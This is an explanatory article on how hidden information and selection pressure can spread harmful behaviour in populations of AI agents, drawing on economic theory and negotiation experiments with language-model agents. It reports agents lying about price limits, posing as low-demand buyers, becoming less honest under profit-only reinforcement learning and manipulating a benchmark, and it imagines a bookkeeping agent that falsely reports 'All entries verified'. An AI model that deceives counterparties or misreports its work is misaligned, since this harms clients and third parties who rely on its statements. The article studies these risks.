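# Information asymmetries and selection pressures as risk factors in populations of AI agents

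## What are information asymmetry and selection pressure in a population of AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf, for instance by answering a firm's customers or bidding for work. When many agents deal with one another, some know things that others do not, which economists call information asymmetry. The population also changes over time through selection, as people keep and copy some agents and drop others. A selection pressure is any feature of the environment that makes one trait more likely than another to be kept or copied. Neither information asymmetry nor selection pressure is harmful in itself, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists both among seven "risk factors", the mechanisms by which groups of agents come to fail. The two can also combine, when hidden information makes a harmful behaviour advantageous and selection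 then spreads it.

### Agents and their private information

An AI agent consists of a large language model (LLM), such as Claude or GPT, a prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any task), tools such as a browser or a payment account, and memory of earlier work. Changing any of these can change the agent's behaviour, so two agents that run on the same model can behave differently. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran markets of twenty agents that solved arithmetic problems with the same model and the same tool. The agents differed only in their prompts, which made some far more accurate than others.

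An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. Game theorists use "agent" more loosely, for anything that picks actions according to a strategy. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the looser sense. Each agent in its simulations is a short program that a language model wrote before play began.

A population is a set of agents that interact or compete and whose make-up can change. Its members need not interact directly. For example, Willis and colleagues describe assistants that belong to different users and share an online service with a traffic cap. The assistants never exchange messages, but if too many of them use the service heavily, it slows down for everyone. Populations of AI agents can also grow very fast because software is easy to copy and, as Hammond and colleagues point out, one costly training run can serve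 millions of instances.

Hammond and colleagues define information asymmetry as a situation in which interacting agents have different levels of information relevant to something they do jointly. Private information is what one agent knows and another cannot observe, and it can concern hidden characteristics or hidden actions. Hidden characteristics are facts about the agent itself, such as which model it runs on, how often it makes mistakes, or the lowest price its principal would accept. Hidden actions are what the agent does after the deal is made, such as whether it read the whole contract or passed the customer's data to someone else. A test before hiring can reveal how accurate an agent is, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will do the work, so the client also has to watch the work or check the result. The two kinds overlap more in AI agents than they do in people, because a prompt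 is a characteristic that produces actions. For example, if an agent's prompt leaves out a checking step, the omission is a hidden characteristic when the agent is hired and leads to a hidden action each time the agent skips the check.

Two agents with the same goal may have different information simply because they lack the time or bandwidth to tell each other everything. Other asymmetries persist because information is worth money, which gives self-interested parties a reason to guard it. Asymmetries also hurt honest parties. A seller with a good product would gladly reveal its quality, but the buyer cannot take the seller's word for it. Hammond and colleagues doubt that more capable AI will solve the problem by default, because more capable agents have the same incentive to withhold or distort information.

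### What selection requires

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential propagation), and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affected the parents' success (heredity). When all three hold, the population changes. Biologists and philosophers disagree about how general these conditions are, but according to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), most still accept them as a fair summary.

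Lewontin wrote that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents because of culture rather than genes. Anything that passes from one AI agent to the next could therefore serve as inheritance. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applied Lewontin's conditions in general terms: AI systems differ in their algorithms and data, developers adapt new versions from old ones, and more accurate, cheaper or more self-preserving versions tend to replace the others. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list prompts, memories, tools and adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a model) as things that agents could inherit. All of these can outlast the agent that first used them. Rewriting, fine-tuning and merging produce variants, and benchmarks, user engagement and sales determine which ones persist.

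Selection can arise in a setup as simple as a company choosing customer-support prompts. Suppose the company runs three versions of its prompt, which is variation. When it opens a new support line, it copies an existing version, which is heredity. If it always copies the version with the fewest complaints, it adds differential propagation, and complaints become a selection pressure. If any one of these conditions is missing, the process stops. A company that picked a version at random, or wrote every new prompt from scratch, could still count complaints, but the count would no longer affect which prompts it ends up with.

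Selection pressure comes from the environment, not the agents, as an experiment described in Lewontin's review shows. The molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules copy themselves in a test tube. An ordinary type and a mutant both doubled every 1.0 minutes, so neither gained on the other. Adding a certain inhibitor slowed the same two types unequally, so that the ordinary type took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant 2.0. If both started in equal numbers and grew freely with the inhibitor present, the mutant would make up about 97% of the molecules after twenty minutes.

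Selection pressure is different from competitive pressure. Hammond and colleagues note in a footnote that competitive pressure can exist even where nothing is able to adapt. For example, two trading programs with frozen code can keep undercutting each other, but the strategies in the market stay the same until somebody replaces one of the programs. Selection can also happen without competition. Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. Neither takes anything from the other, but the strain that divides faster comes to make up most of the population.

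In economics, "adverse selection" means that bad goods drive out good ones because buyers cannot tell them apart, as in the used-car market that George Akerlof described in 1970. Despite its name, it does not require anything to be copied or inherited. Owners of good cars decline to sell at the price offered, and the average quality of the cars on sale quickly falls. Adverse selection can still contribute to selection that does involve copying. If the operators of good agents withdraw from a market and newcomers then copy the agents still for sale, a temporary shortage of quality becomes a lasting change in the population.

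### Four routes by which behaviour adapts

Agents in a population can come to behave differently by at least four routes, and only some of these involve selection between agents.

Gradient training adjusts a model's weights in small steps so that the model scores better on some objective. Hammond and colleagues call this the most salient selection pressure on today's strongest systems. In the same chapter, however, they liken it to the development of a single organism, and compare evolution instead to the choices developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, copy or ban. The comparison with development fits a population better, because training changes one model without removing any from the population. Training can still make models more harmful. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, El and Zou found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to win an audience's approval in a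 competitive setting also showed more harmful behaviour.

In prompt rewriting, also known as self-evolution, an agent reviews its results and edits its own prompt while its weights stay fixed. In 2026, Ying and colleagues built a bidding arena in which agents that revised their own instructions came to misrepresent their abilities. Here too, no agent is removed or copied.

Imitation between users is selection, with people doing the copying. Willis and colleagues simulate 512 users, each with an assistant. A user's setup consists of a model and a general attitude, "Collective" or "Selfish". Every generation, a user meets a random peer, learns the peer's setup and payoff, and may switch to it. The chance of switching follows a standard formula from evolutionary game theory, the Fermi rule:

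chance of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

The gap is the peer's payoff minus one's own, and β sets how strongly success counts. The simulation uses β = 1, so on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time and a peer with the largest possible lead 73% of the time. Over many generations, even this partial preference can be enough for more successful choices to spread. The simulation assumes that users can tell each other which AI model and attitude they chose, but not the strategy the assistant actually runs, because that is usually opaque to its own user as well. Users therefore spread behaviour that none of them has inspected, which makes information asymmetry part of the selection process.

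A market can replace agents without any agent imitating another. In the arithmetic markets of Pilgrim and colleagues, each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and gains or loses money in every round. An agent whose balance falls below zero leaves, and its successor gets a reworded copy of a prompt drawn from the five most profitable survivors. The agents have no memory, receive no feedback and never learn the payment rule, so individual agents don't adapt and only the market's membership changes.

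The difference affects how easily an investigator can explain a bad outcome. If an agent has rewritten its own prompt, the investigator can read the successive drafts and may find the one that introduced exaggeration, along with the reasoning behind it. Replacement leaves no such reasoning to find, because every agent followed the instructions it was given. Outside the laboratory, these routes will often operate at the same time. For example, a developer might retrain the model while users trade prompts and a platform removes the listings that earn nothing.

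### Where the pairing comes from

The taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues, the work of 44 researchers, begins with three ways in which groups of agents fail. In miscoordination, agents that share a goal still do not manage to act together. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have left some of them better off and none worse off. Collusion is cooperation where nobody outside the group wants it, such as sellers' agents keeping prices high. The seven risk factors are the mechanisms behind these failures:

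- information asymmetries
- network effects, where small changes in how agents are connected alter the whole group
- selection pressures
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops
- problems of commitment and trust
- emergent agency, meaning goals or abilities that exist only at the level of the group
- multi-agent security

The paper describes these categories as "neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive". For example, private information may start a conflict, a feedback loop may escalate it, and a lack of trust may keep the agents from ending it.

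They claim that information asymmetries, where some agents have private information, can cause miscoordination between agents that share a goal, and failed bargains and deception between agents with different goals. They also claim that selection pressures may shape agents in harmful ways. Competition may favour undesirable dispositions, training on human data may pass on human biases, and agents that keep adapting to one another may acquire capabilities nobody intended. They expect these changes to happen faster than in biology because software can be rewritten and recombined almost at will.

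How the two factors combine gets much less attention. Only one of the taxonomy's thirteen case studies carries both labels. It is an experiment with two driving models, one fine-tuned on the American rule of yielding to the right for emergency vehicles and the other on the Indian rule of yielding to the left. Neither could know the other's rule, and together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The failure involved neither dishonesty nor competition for survival. Deception is a stronger link between the two factors, and the taxonomy lists it under both, because private information creates opportunities for it and competition might select for it. The taxonomy calls such selection plausible and argues for it largely from human evolution. The idea that hidden information and selection together produce harmful agents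 is therefore an inference from two separate claims, and it needs its own evidence. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the taxonomy in February 2025, says that most of the dynamics it describes had not yet emerged. Whether deployed agents evolve at all is still disputed, and *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) urges precaution in response to a critic who thinks the danger is overstated.

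### What counts as harm

Harm here means loss to the parties an agent deals with, to its own users, or to outsiders. Low earnings or bankruptcy do not in themselves mean that an agent has harmed anyone, and colluding agents can earn a lot at their customers' expense. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts an agent as exploiting an information asymmetry only if it gains by acting on privileged information and others, or the group's common objective, end up worse off. Its test case is a negotiation in which the supplier learns that the purchaser is in a hurry and has no other supplier. Judging whether the purchaser is worse off requires a baseline, or every shrewd bargain would count as harm. A reasonable baseline is the deal the two would have reached had both known the same facts.

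### An example: bookkeeping agents for hire

Suppose small firms hire bookkeeping agents through an online marketplace. One kind of agent compares every receipt with the bank statement. Another has a shorter prompt that happens to omit this step, but it still ends every month's work with "All entries verified." The two sets of books look alike, and a client will not discover the difference until a tax inspection a year or more later. The agent that skips the comparison uses less computing time, so it costs less and delivers sooner, and its ratings climb.

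New operators model their prompts on the best-rated listings, and the platform removes agents that get no orders. After some months, most of the agents on offer no longer compare receipts with bank statements, although no operator decided to cheat and few know what their agents leave out. The clients bear the loss, and so does the tax authority, which had no part in any of the deals.

If clients could see whether an agent had made the comparison, those who cared about it would stop hiring agents that skip it, and the short prompt would lose its advantage. If instead nobody copied successful listings or removed unsuccessful ones, the false assurance would still cost some clients money, but only clients of that particular agent.

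## What goes wrong when one agent knows what another does not?

The clients in the bookkeeping example lost money by paying for a check that never took place. Hidden information can also do harm when no sale happens, because a buyer who fears a bad deal may turn down a good one. Economists explained how this happens among human traders decades before language models existed. Their arguments depend only on each side's information and goals, so they apply equally to software that trades for people.

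### How a market can disappear

In a simple version of Akerlof's used-car market, a car's quality q is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The owner values the car at q and a buyer values it at 1.5q, so every car ought to change hands. If both sides could see the quality, a car with q = 0.6 would sell for between 0.6 and 0.9.

Now suppose that only the owner can see q. Buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so they must offer the same price p for any of them. Owners accept only if their car is worth no more than p to them. The cars on offer range in quality from 0 to p, with an average of p/2. To a buyer, the average car is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p. Buyers would therefore lose money on average at any price above zero, so nobody trades.

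A buyer who assumes that every car is for sale expects an average quality of 0.5 and will pay up to 0.75. At that price, the owners of the best quarter of the cars withdraw, so the average quality drops to 0.375 and the buyer will pay only 0.5625. Each further round cuts the price by another 25%, and the market collapses. The traders lose the whole available gain, which averages 0.25 per car, even though nobody has lied or made a mistake.

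The result depends on how much more the buyers value the cars than the owners do. If a car is worth k × q to buyers, the average car on offer at price p is worth kp/2 to them, which covers the price if k is at least 2. With k = 2.5 and a price of 1, every car is offered for sale and buyers gain 0.25 on average. Hidden quality therefore does the most harm where the gains from trade are modest. An operator who rents out an AI agent is in the car owner's position if the operator knows the agent's error rate and the client doesn't.

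### When each side hides what a deal is worth to it

The hidden fact in Akerlof's market matters to both sides, because a bad car is bad for whoever owns it. In ordinary haggling each side hides only its own valuation, which seems a smaller problem. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that it still causes losses. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller who each know only their own valuation. The two valuations come independently from ranges that overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that a deal makes sense. No procedure for trading can then meet all four of these conditions:

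- the two trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does, and only then
- neither side gains by acting as if its valuation were different
- neither side expects to lose by taking part
- no outsider has to put in money

"Procedure" covers haggling, auctions, sealed bids, mediators and anything else the two might agree to use.

The loss is easy to calculate when each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Let d be the buyer's valuation minus the seller's. For positive values, d has density 1 − d, so the gains from all sensible deals average ∫d(1 − d)dd from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The best procedure that meets the last three conditions allows a trade only if d is at least 1/4. The same integral from 1/4 to 1 is 9/64, which is 27/32 of the possible gains, so this procedure loses about 16% of them.

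A simple sealed-bid procedure reaches this limit. The buyer and the seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high, they trade at the midpoint. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this game, also in 1983. In its best-known equilibrium, a buyer with valuation b bids 2b/3 + 1/12, and a seller with valuation s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4. For example, a buyer who values the good at 0.6 bids 0.48, and a seller who values it at 0.5 asks for 0.58, so they don't trade even though both could have gained. Across all possible valuations, the two miss 44% of the trades that would benefit both, but they lose only 16% of the potential gains because the missed trades are the ones with little to gain.

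A platform could get honest bids by charging the buyer whatever the seller asked and paying the seller whatever the buyer bid. Neither side's figure would then affect its own price, so neither would have a reason to misstate it. But on every sale the platform would lose an amount equal to the entire gain from the trade, and someone else would have to cover the loss.

### Why disputes can end in a fight

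Failed sales are a mild outcome compared with what happens when two parties can hurt each other. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight at all. Since fighting is costly, some settlement should leave both sides better off than a war would. One of his answers was that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. (Another was that they may be unable to commit to keeping a settlement.)

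Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning all of it in a fight. Fighting costs A 10. It costs B either 10 or 40, and only B knows which. A fight is worth 40 to A, and either 40 or 10 to B. A can make one final offer. If A offers B 40, B accepts in either case and A keeps 60. If A offers 10, A keeps 90 when B's costs are high, but ends up in a fight worth 40 when they are low. If A thinks the two cases are equally likely, the low offer is worth 65 on average, so A makes the low offer. Half the time they fight, even though any split that gave B between 40 and 60 would have been better for both.

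B can't prevent this by announcing that its costs are low. A B with high costs would say the same, since it would gain 30 if A believed it. Two AI agents in a dispute over a shared server or a domain name face the same problem if one can impose costs on the other and neither can verify how much the other can bear.

### Why greater capability does not remove the losses

The car buyers reason perfectly, the sealed-bid traders play their best strategies, and A makes the offer with the highest expected value, so more intelligence would not change what any of them does. This is the theoretical basis for Hammond and colleagues' doubt that capable AI would solve the problem by default. The losses come from incentives, and only a change in those incentives, such as a way to prove the hidden fact, can remove them.

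Skill can even make the outcome worse. In the sealed-bid game, two naive traders who wrote down their true valuations would make every sensible deal and collect the full gain of 1/6. But a buyer facing an honest seller does best by bidding two thirds of what the good is worth to him, which earns him a third more on average than bidding honestly. The total gain then drops from about 0.167 to 0.148, and the seller loses more than that difference because the buyer gains.

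Researchers need experiments to find out whether language-model agents behave like the skilled traders or the naive ones. These agents learn from human text and are then trained to be helpful, so there is no strong reason to expect them to play equilibrium strategies.

### Agents that know the other side's limit

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, gave bargaining agents an advantage that should be valuable. The agents haggled over ten groceries, including rice, salt and tuna. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's lowest acceptable price was between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's highest was between $2.10 and $3.00. They played the sealed-bid game with conversation and repeated attempts. In each round, the two agents exchanged messages and named a price at the same time. They traded at the midpoint if the bid reached the asking price, and otherwise continued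 for up to six rounds.

The experimenters told both agents, only one, or neither what the other's limit was. Agents that were not told still knew the range the other's limit came from. Five models each played 320 negotiations against copies of themselves, and between 97.5% and 100% ended in a deal, depending on the model and the condition. This is consistent with the theorem of Myerson and Satterthwaite, because the two ranges never overlapped. Any seller could accept $2.10 for the rice and any buyer could pay it, so both sides always knew a price that would suit them both.

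When only one agent knew both price limits, it got less than half of the surplus (the difference between the limits), even though economic theory predicts that the side with more information will take most of it. When both agents knew both limits, the split was close to even. The table below compares each agent's share with its share when neither knew the other's limit.

| Model | Seller's share, neither informed | Seller's share, only seller informed | Buyer's share, neither informed | Buyer's share, only buyer informed |
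|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.3% | 28.7% | 52.7% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.8% | 28.1% | 51.7% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.0% | 32.7% | 49.0% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.6% | 41.7% | 40.4% | 34.5% |

Every model did worse, in both roles, after learning what the other side could pay or accept. If harm means getting a worse deal than two equally informed agents would have reached, the better-informed agent's client was harmed here.

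Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain this by anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull the final one towards it. In their account, the uninformed agent opens with an extreme price and the informed agent gives way towards it. (One passage in the paper has the uninformed side making the concessions, but the reported shares contradict it.)

An agent that knows the other's limit may also ask for less. In one negotiation over a loaf of bread, neither agent knew the other's limit. The buyer opened at $1.50 and the seller at $3.20, and they settled at $2.30, close to the midpoint. A seller who knew that the buyer's limit was $2.64 would have had little reason to ask for $3.20. If it had opened at $2.64 and the two had again met halfway, the price would have been $2.07. The study did not test this explanation, but it fits the direction of the results, since an uninformed agent can make an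 unrealistic demand in good faith.

### Agents that know what the other side wants

An agent may need to know more than a price before it can use its knowledge cleverly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate the purchase of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery date, model, warranty and trade-in value. Each agent had its own random weights for these terms, so a seller who doesn't care about the warranty, for instance, could give way on it in return for a higher price.

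In some runs, an agent received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The prompt described the other side's critical items as leverage and included the instruction "Never give them away for free" for things only the other side valued. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition with the model Qwen3-235B and scored the results on a scale where 0 is an agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal.

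With no list on either side, buyers scored 0.650 on average and sellers 0.446. Giving the list to the seller alone raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. Based on the paper's standard errors, and assuming the runs are independent, the buyer's gain is more than three standard errors from zero and the seller's loss is less than two. In a repeat with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained almost the same amount, 0.070, but the seller lost only 0.016, which could easily be due to chance. The experiments give good evidence that the seller's knowledge helped the buyer and did not help the seller, but much weaker evidence that it hurt the seller. Giving the list to the buyer alone changed little with either model.

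Misreading the other side did not cause the failure. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract beliefs from the agents' written reasoning, and by the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of informed buyers' stated beliefs about the seller's priorities were correct. One informed buyer correctly noted before the first offer that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service.

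Sellers tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, usually without gaining anything on their own priorities in the same turn. When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service, buyers got their way in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers did not make up for this on price. When the seller gave in on the model or interior, the average sale price was within $1,000 of the average when the buyer gave in.

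As in the grocery negotiations, the final price followed the first price mentioned much more closely than it followed either side's weights. The prompts may partly explain this, since they encouraged concessions by telling every agent that "Making a deal is important!" and that almost any agreement was better than none. But buyers had the same instructions, and Qwen buyers tended to withhold what they thought the seller wanted. Sellers were accommodating with both models, and DeepSeek-R1 buyers were too, so the buyers' toughness seems specific to Qwen.

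The researchers also tried making each agent write out a trade before every offer, naming what it would give and what it would demand in return. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they did make were no more efficient. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was sensible on its own, but the seller did not respond to the trade the buyer had offered.

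### Private demand in a supply contract

In the grocery and car experiments, the advantage was knowledge about the other side. Businesses more often have private knowledge about themselves, and the evidence for that case looks different. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied a shop's agent that buys stock from a supplier's agent. Large firms already automate such negotiations. Walmart, for example, uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

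In one experiment, a buyer agent and a seller agent bargain over a quantity and a total payment, alternating offers for at most ten rounds. The buyer knows whether demand for the product will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller knows only that the two cases are equally likely. Each unit costs 30 to make and sells in the shop for 60. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 2,160 negotiations against copies of themselves, half of them with a high-demand buyer. The experimenters also varied who made the first offer and how much value each side lost with every extra round.

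Qi Feng, Guoming Lai and Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu solved this game in 2015. Their solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and revises those beliefs consistently with what the other side does. Liang and Xu used it as their benchmark, along with a version they derived for games in which the buyer moves first. Equilibrium players would settle after 1.25 rounds on average.

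The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of the negotiations and captured 95.4% of the surplus before any penalty for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, and the delay penalty set in the prompts reduced the surplus they kept to 66.2%, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because agents can exchange offers in seconds and a real firm may lose almost nothing by waiting for two more offers. Liang and Xu treat the 66.2% figure as a stress test.

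Part of the delay came from how sellers handled not knowing the buyer's demand. In equilibrium, a seller who moves first screens buyers with an offer that high-demand buyers accept and low-demand buyers counter, so the reply reveals the buyer's type. The sellers in the experiment instead opened with 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between the quantities that suit the two types. Buyers who moved first revealed much more about their demand, proposing 77.8 units on average when it was high and 41.6 when it was low.

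Buyers, the informed side, did not systematically lose here. They took 53.5% of the surplus on average, compared with about 45% in equilibrium. Their share was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models, and it was 91% in games between two copies of Qwen3-Max. These differences seem to come from how hard each model bargains as a seller. They cannot come from the private information, because every buyer had the same information.

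Games between different models support the same conclusion. Gemini-3-Pro captured 67% of the surplus when buying from the other two flagship models, while Qwen3-Max kept only 27% when selling to them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than the weaker GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller. A client who doesn't know which model the other side is using therefore lacks information that may matter as much as the state of demand.

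Some agents agreed to contracts that lost their own clients money, although the prompt forbade it. The three flagship models had no such deals, but they made up 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's completed negotiations and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's. One buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units that it could expect to bring in about $2,161, and said this left a small profit margin. Buyers lost money more often than sellers (5.1% of deals against 1.4%), even though buyers held the private information. A seller only has to compare the payment with its costs, but a buyer has to estimate sales when demand is uncertain, and the extra information was of little use to an agent that could not do that calculation. Greater capability does remove this kind of loss, which comes from error rather than incentives.

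### How often the agents mislead

The agents in these studies often tried to mislead each other, but the measured rate depends heavily on how misleading behavior is defined and who judges it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read each conversation and rate, from 0 to 4, how honest the agents with private information were. An outright lie about one's limit scored 0, a misleading but technically true claim scored 1, and silence about facts that would hurt one's case scored 2. When only one side was informed, that side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 for all five models. When neither side knew the other's limit, sellers scored lower than buyers with every model.

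In the bread negotiation, the seller was Claude Opus 4.7, which could accept as little as $1.32. It rejected the buyer's offer of $1.50, saying that this "barely covers the flour and time", and later claimed that it could not go below $2.30. It sold the loaf at that price and took 74% of the surplus. In another negotiation, a GPT-5.2 seller truthfully revealed that $1.20 was the least it could accept for two pounds of bananas. It sold them for $1.55 and got 44% of the surplus. These are only two trials, which the researchers chose as illustrations.

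Miceli-Barone and colleagues point out that the five models differed in honesty but earned nearly the same amount on average, about half of the surplus. These averages can't show whether lying was profitable, because each model traded with copies of itself. Whatever the seller gained, the buyer lost, so the average would be near half regardless of the model's honesty. A test of whether lying is profitable would compare honest and dishonest sellers facing the same buyers.

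Liang and Xu looked for one deception, in which a buyer with high demand poses as a buyer with low demand. A simplified calculation shows that posing can earn more than honesty when the buyer's bargaining position is weak. If both sides knew that demand was high, the best contract would create a surplus of about $2,161, while a low-demand contract creates about $961. If the seller is strong enough to leave buyers only 13% of the surplus, an honest high-demand buyer earns about $281. A high-demand buyer that poses as a low-demand one gets 40 units for about $2,036, sells them all for $2,400 and earns $364. If the two sides split the surplus evenly, the buyer earns $1,080 by being honest and only $720 by posing.

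High-demand buyers did pose as the other type more often than low-demand buyers, in 13.8% of their turns against 1.3%. Across all buyers, flagship models posed more often than the weakest tier, at 11.1% against 4.5%. But high-demand buyers posed least when delay hurt them most, which is when the theory predicts the most posing. They seem to have picked up the tactic without the reasoning that determines when to use it.

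In a second classification, based only on what buyers told sellers, high-demand buyers posed as the other type in just 4.0% of turns. By contrast, 56.5% of all turns combined a public appeal to fairness with purely self-interested private reasoning, which many people would regard as ordinary haggling. The grocery judge was similarly strict. It gave 0 for honesty to a seller who had quoted a "market rate" of $2.65 for rice and called an offer of $2.45 "a bit tight" when the seller's limit was $2.08.

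The studies report no checks of these honesty ratings against human judgement. In the grocery study, GPT-5.2 was both the judge and one of the five models judged. Its input included both true limits, which makes a false claim about a limit easy to spot, but not the agents' private reasoning. Liang and Xu used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, and none of the agents in their study came from the same company. They say that no human annotators validated its deception labels.

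They did check how their software read the contracts. A second model extracted the terms again for 300 negotiations and agreed on the quantity in all 276 deals and on the payment in all but one. The car study has no honesty scores, but its measure of what agents believed also relies on an unchecked language model. The findings about prices and profits are therefore much better supported than the findings about deception.

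### What changes when agents train for profit

All the results so far come from models that had not been trained to bargain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and shifts towards those that earn a higher reward. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, with no term for honesty. They used two training algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, and trained the buyer alone, the seller alone, or one model in both roles.

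Training the seller shifted the advantage to the informed side, as economists would expect. Before training, the uninformed buyer took 63% of the surplus when bargaining with an informed seller. After the seller was trained with CISPO, the average sale price was above the buyer's own limit, so the buyer's average surplus was slightly below zero. The seller's honesty score fell by 0.72 points with CISPO and by 0.44 with GRPO. Training the buyer instead lowered the buyer's honesty score by about 0.35.

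GRPO training raised the seller's price by 0.345 of the surplus when only the seller was informed and by 0.370 when both sides were. This does not show that sellers learned to exploit what they knew, since they mainly learned to ask for more. Trained buyers came closer to using an information advantage. They pushed the price down by 0.454 of the surplus when only they were informed, compared with 0.306 when both sides were. The judge's honesty scores may partly reflect the tone of the conversation, because the untrained seller's score also fell by about 0.1 in the CISPO runs that trained only the buyer.

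Training hardly changed the agents' messages. After CISPO training in both roles, one seller wrote that it was looking for a fair price that benefited both parties, and asked for $7.00 for a bag of salt when the buyer's limit was $6.17. They settled at $6.50. A buyer that compared each price with its own limit would have refused. The harm a trained seller does therefore depends a good deal on how weak a buyer it meets.

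Tougher demands also led to more failed negotiations, and the two sides lost the whole surplus each time. Training only the seller with CISPO, when only the seller was informed, reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal by 28 percentage points. The drop was smaller when one model was trained with CISPO in both roles, but the two sides still lost overall. When an informed buyer faced an uninformed seller, the seller's average share of the surplus rose by 15 percentage points and the buyer's fell by 22, so their combined share fell from 90% to 83%.

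In an older example, training led to manipulation that nobody had asked for. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2023), Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Michael Wellman simulated a market whose trades determined a benchmark, a published reference price on which other contracts depend. One trader held outside contracts that paid more when the benchmark moved in its favor. Through reinforcement learning, it learned to shift the benchmark with its trades. It earned less in the market, but its contracts gained more than it gave up, at the expense of the people on the other side of them. Those people could not see why the trader was placing its orders, and many of them may not have traded in the market at all.

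## When does selection favour dishonest agents over honest ones?

The trader in the benchmark study learned to manipulate prices because manipulation was profitable. In a population, a profitable dishonest practice can spread even if no agent learns anything, because operators copy the agents that earn most. Whether dishonesty is profitable depends on how often others discover it. It also depends on how many other agents are dishonest, because buyers who expect fraud offer less to everyone. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed in the 1970s to explain how animals behave in conflicts, combines these influences in one equation.

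### How a strategy's share grows or shrinks

In classical game theory, a rational player works out which strategy will give the highest payoff. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) describes the evolutionary version, in which each member of a population simply has a strategy, and strategies with high payoffs spread through inheritance, learning, copying or infection.

The standard model is replicator dynamics, in which the growth rate of a strategy's share equals its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Suppose that a share x of the agents is honest and the rest cheat. The average payoff is then x times the honest payoff plus (1 − x) times the cheating payoff, so honest agents beat the average by (1 − x) times the difference between the two. Multiplying this growth rate by x gives the change in the honest share:

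change in x per unit of time = x(1 − x) × (honest payoff − cheating payoff)

The honest share grows whenever honest agents earn more than dishonest ones. The factor x(1 − x) makes the change slow when either strategy is rare and zero when one has no users, so an absent strategy never appears.

*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) describes two processes that lead to this equation. Individuals may reproduce at a rate proportional to their payoff, or imitate better performers with a probability proportional to the gain they expect. The equation can therefore describe not only bacteria that divide but also operators who copy each other's prompts.

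### A market with honest and cheating sellers

The following market is an illustration invented here, not a published model, and its numbers serve only to keep the arithmetic easy. Agents sell a service that is worth 10 to a buyer if the agent really performs it and nothing otherwise. An honest agent spends 3 on the work. A cheat spends nothing and claims to have done it. Buyers cannot tell the two apart, but they know the honest share x, so they pay 10x. With probability d, a check exposes a cheat before the money changes hands, and the cheat then earns nothing and pays a penalty of 5. The payoffs per sale are:

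honest payoff = 10x − 3

cheating payoff = (1 − d) × 10x − 5d

Subtracting the second from the first leaves d(10x + 5) − 3, so honesty spreads when

d(10x + 5) > 3

The left side is a cheat's expected loss from exposure, made up of the price and the penalty, and the right side is what it saves by not doing the work.

As in Akerlof's market, hidden information forces buyers to pay every seller the same price. If buyers could see who does the work, they would pay honest agents 10 and cheats nothing. Honest agents would earn 7, cheats would earn at most zero, and honesty would spread from any starting share. The detection probability d measures how much of the hidden information comes out in time. The model does not require intent to deceive, so the bookkeeping agent whose prompt omits a step counts as a cheat.

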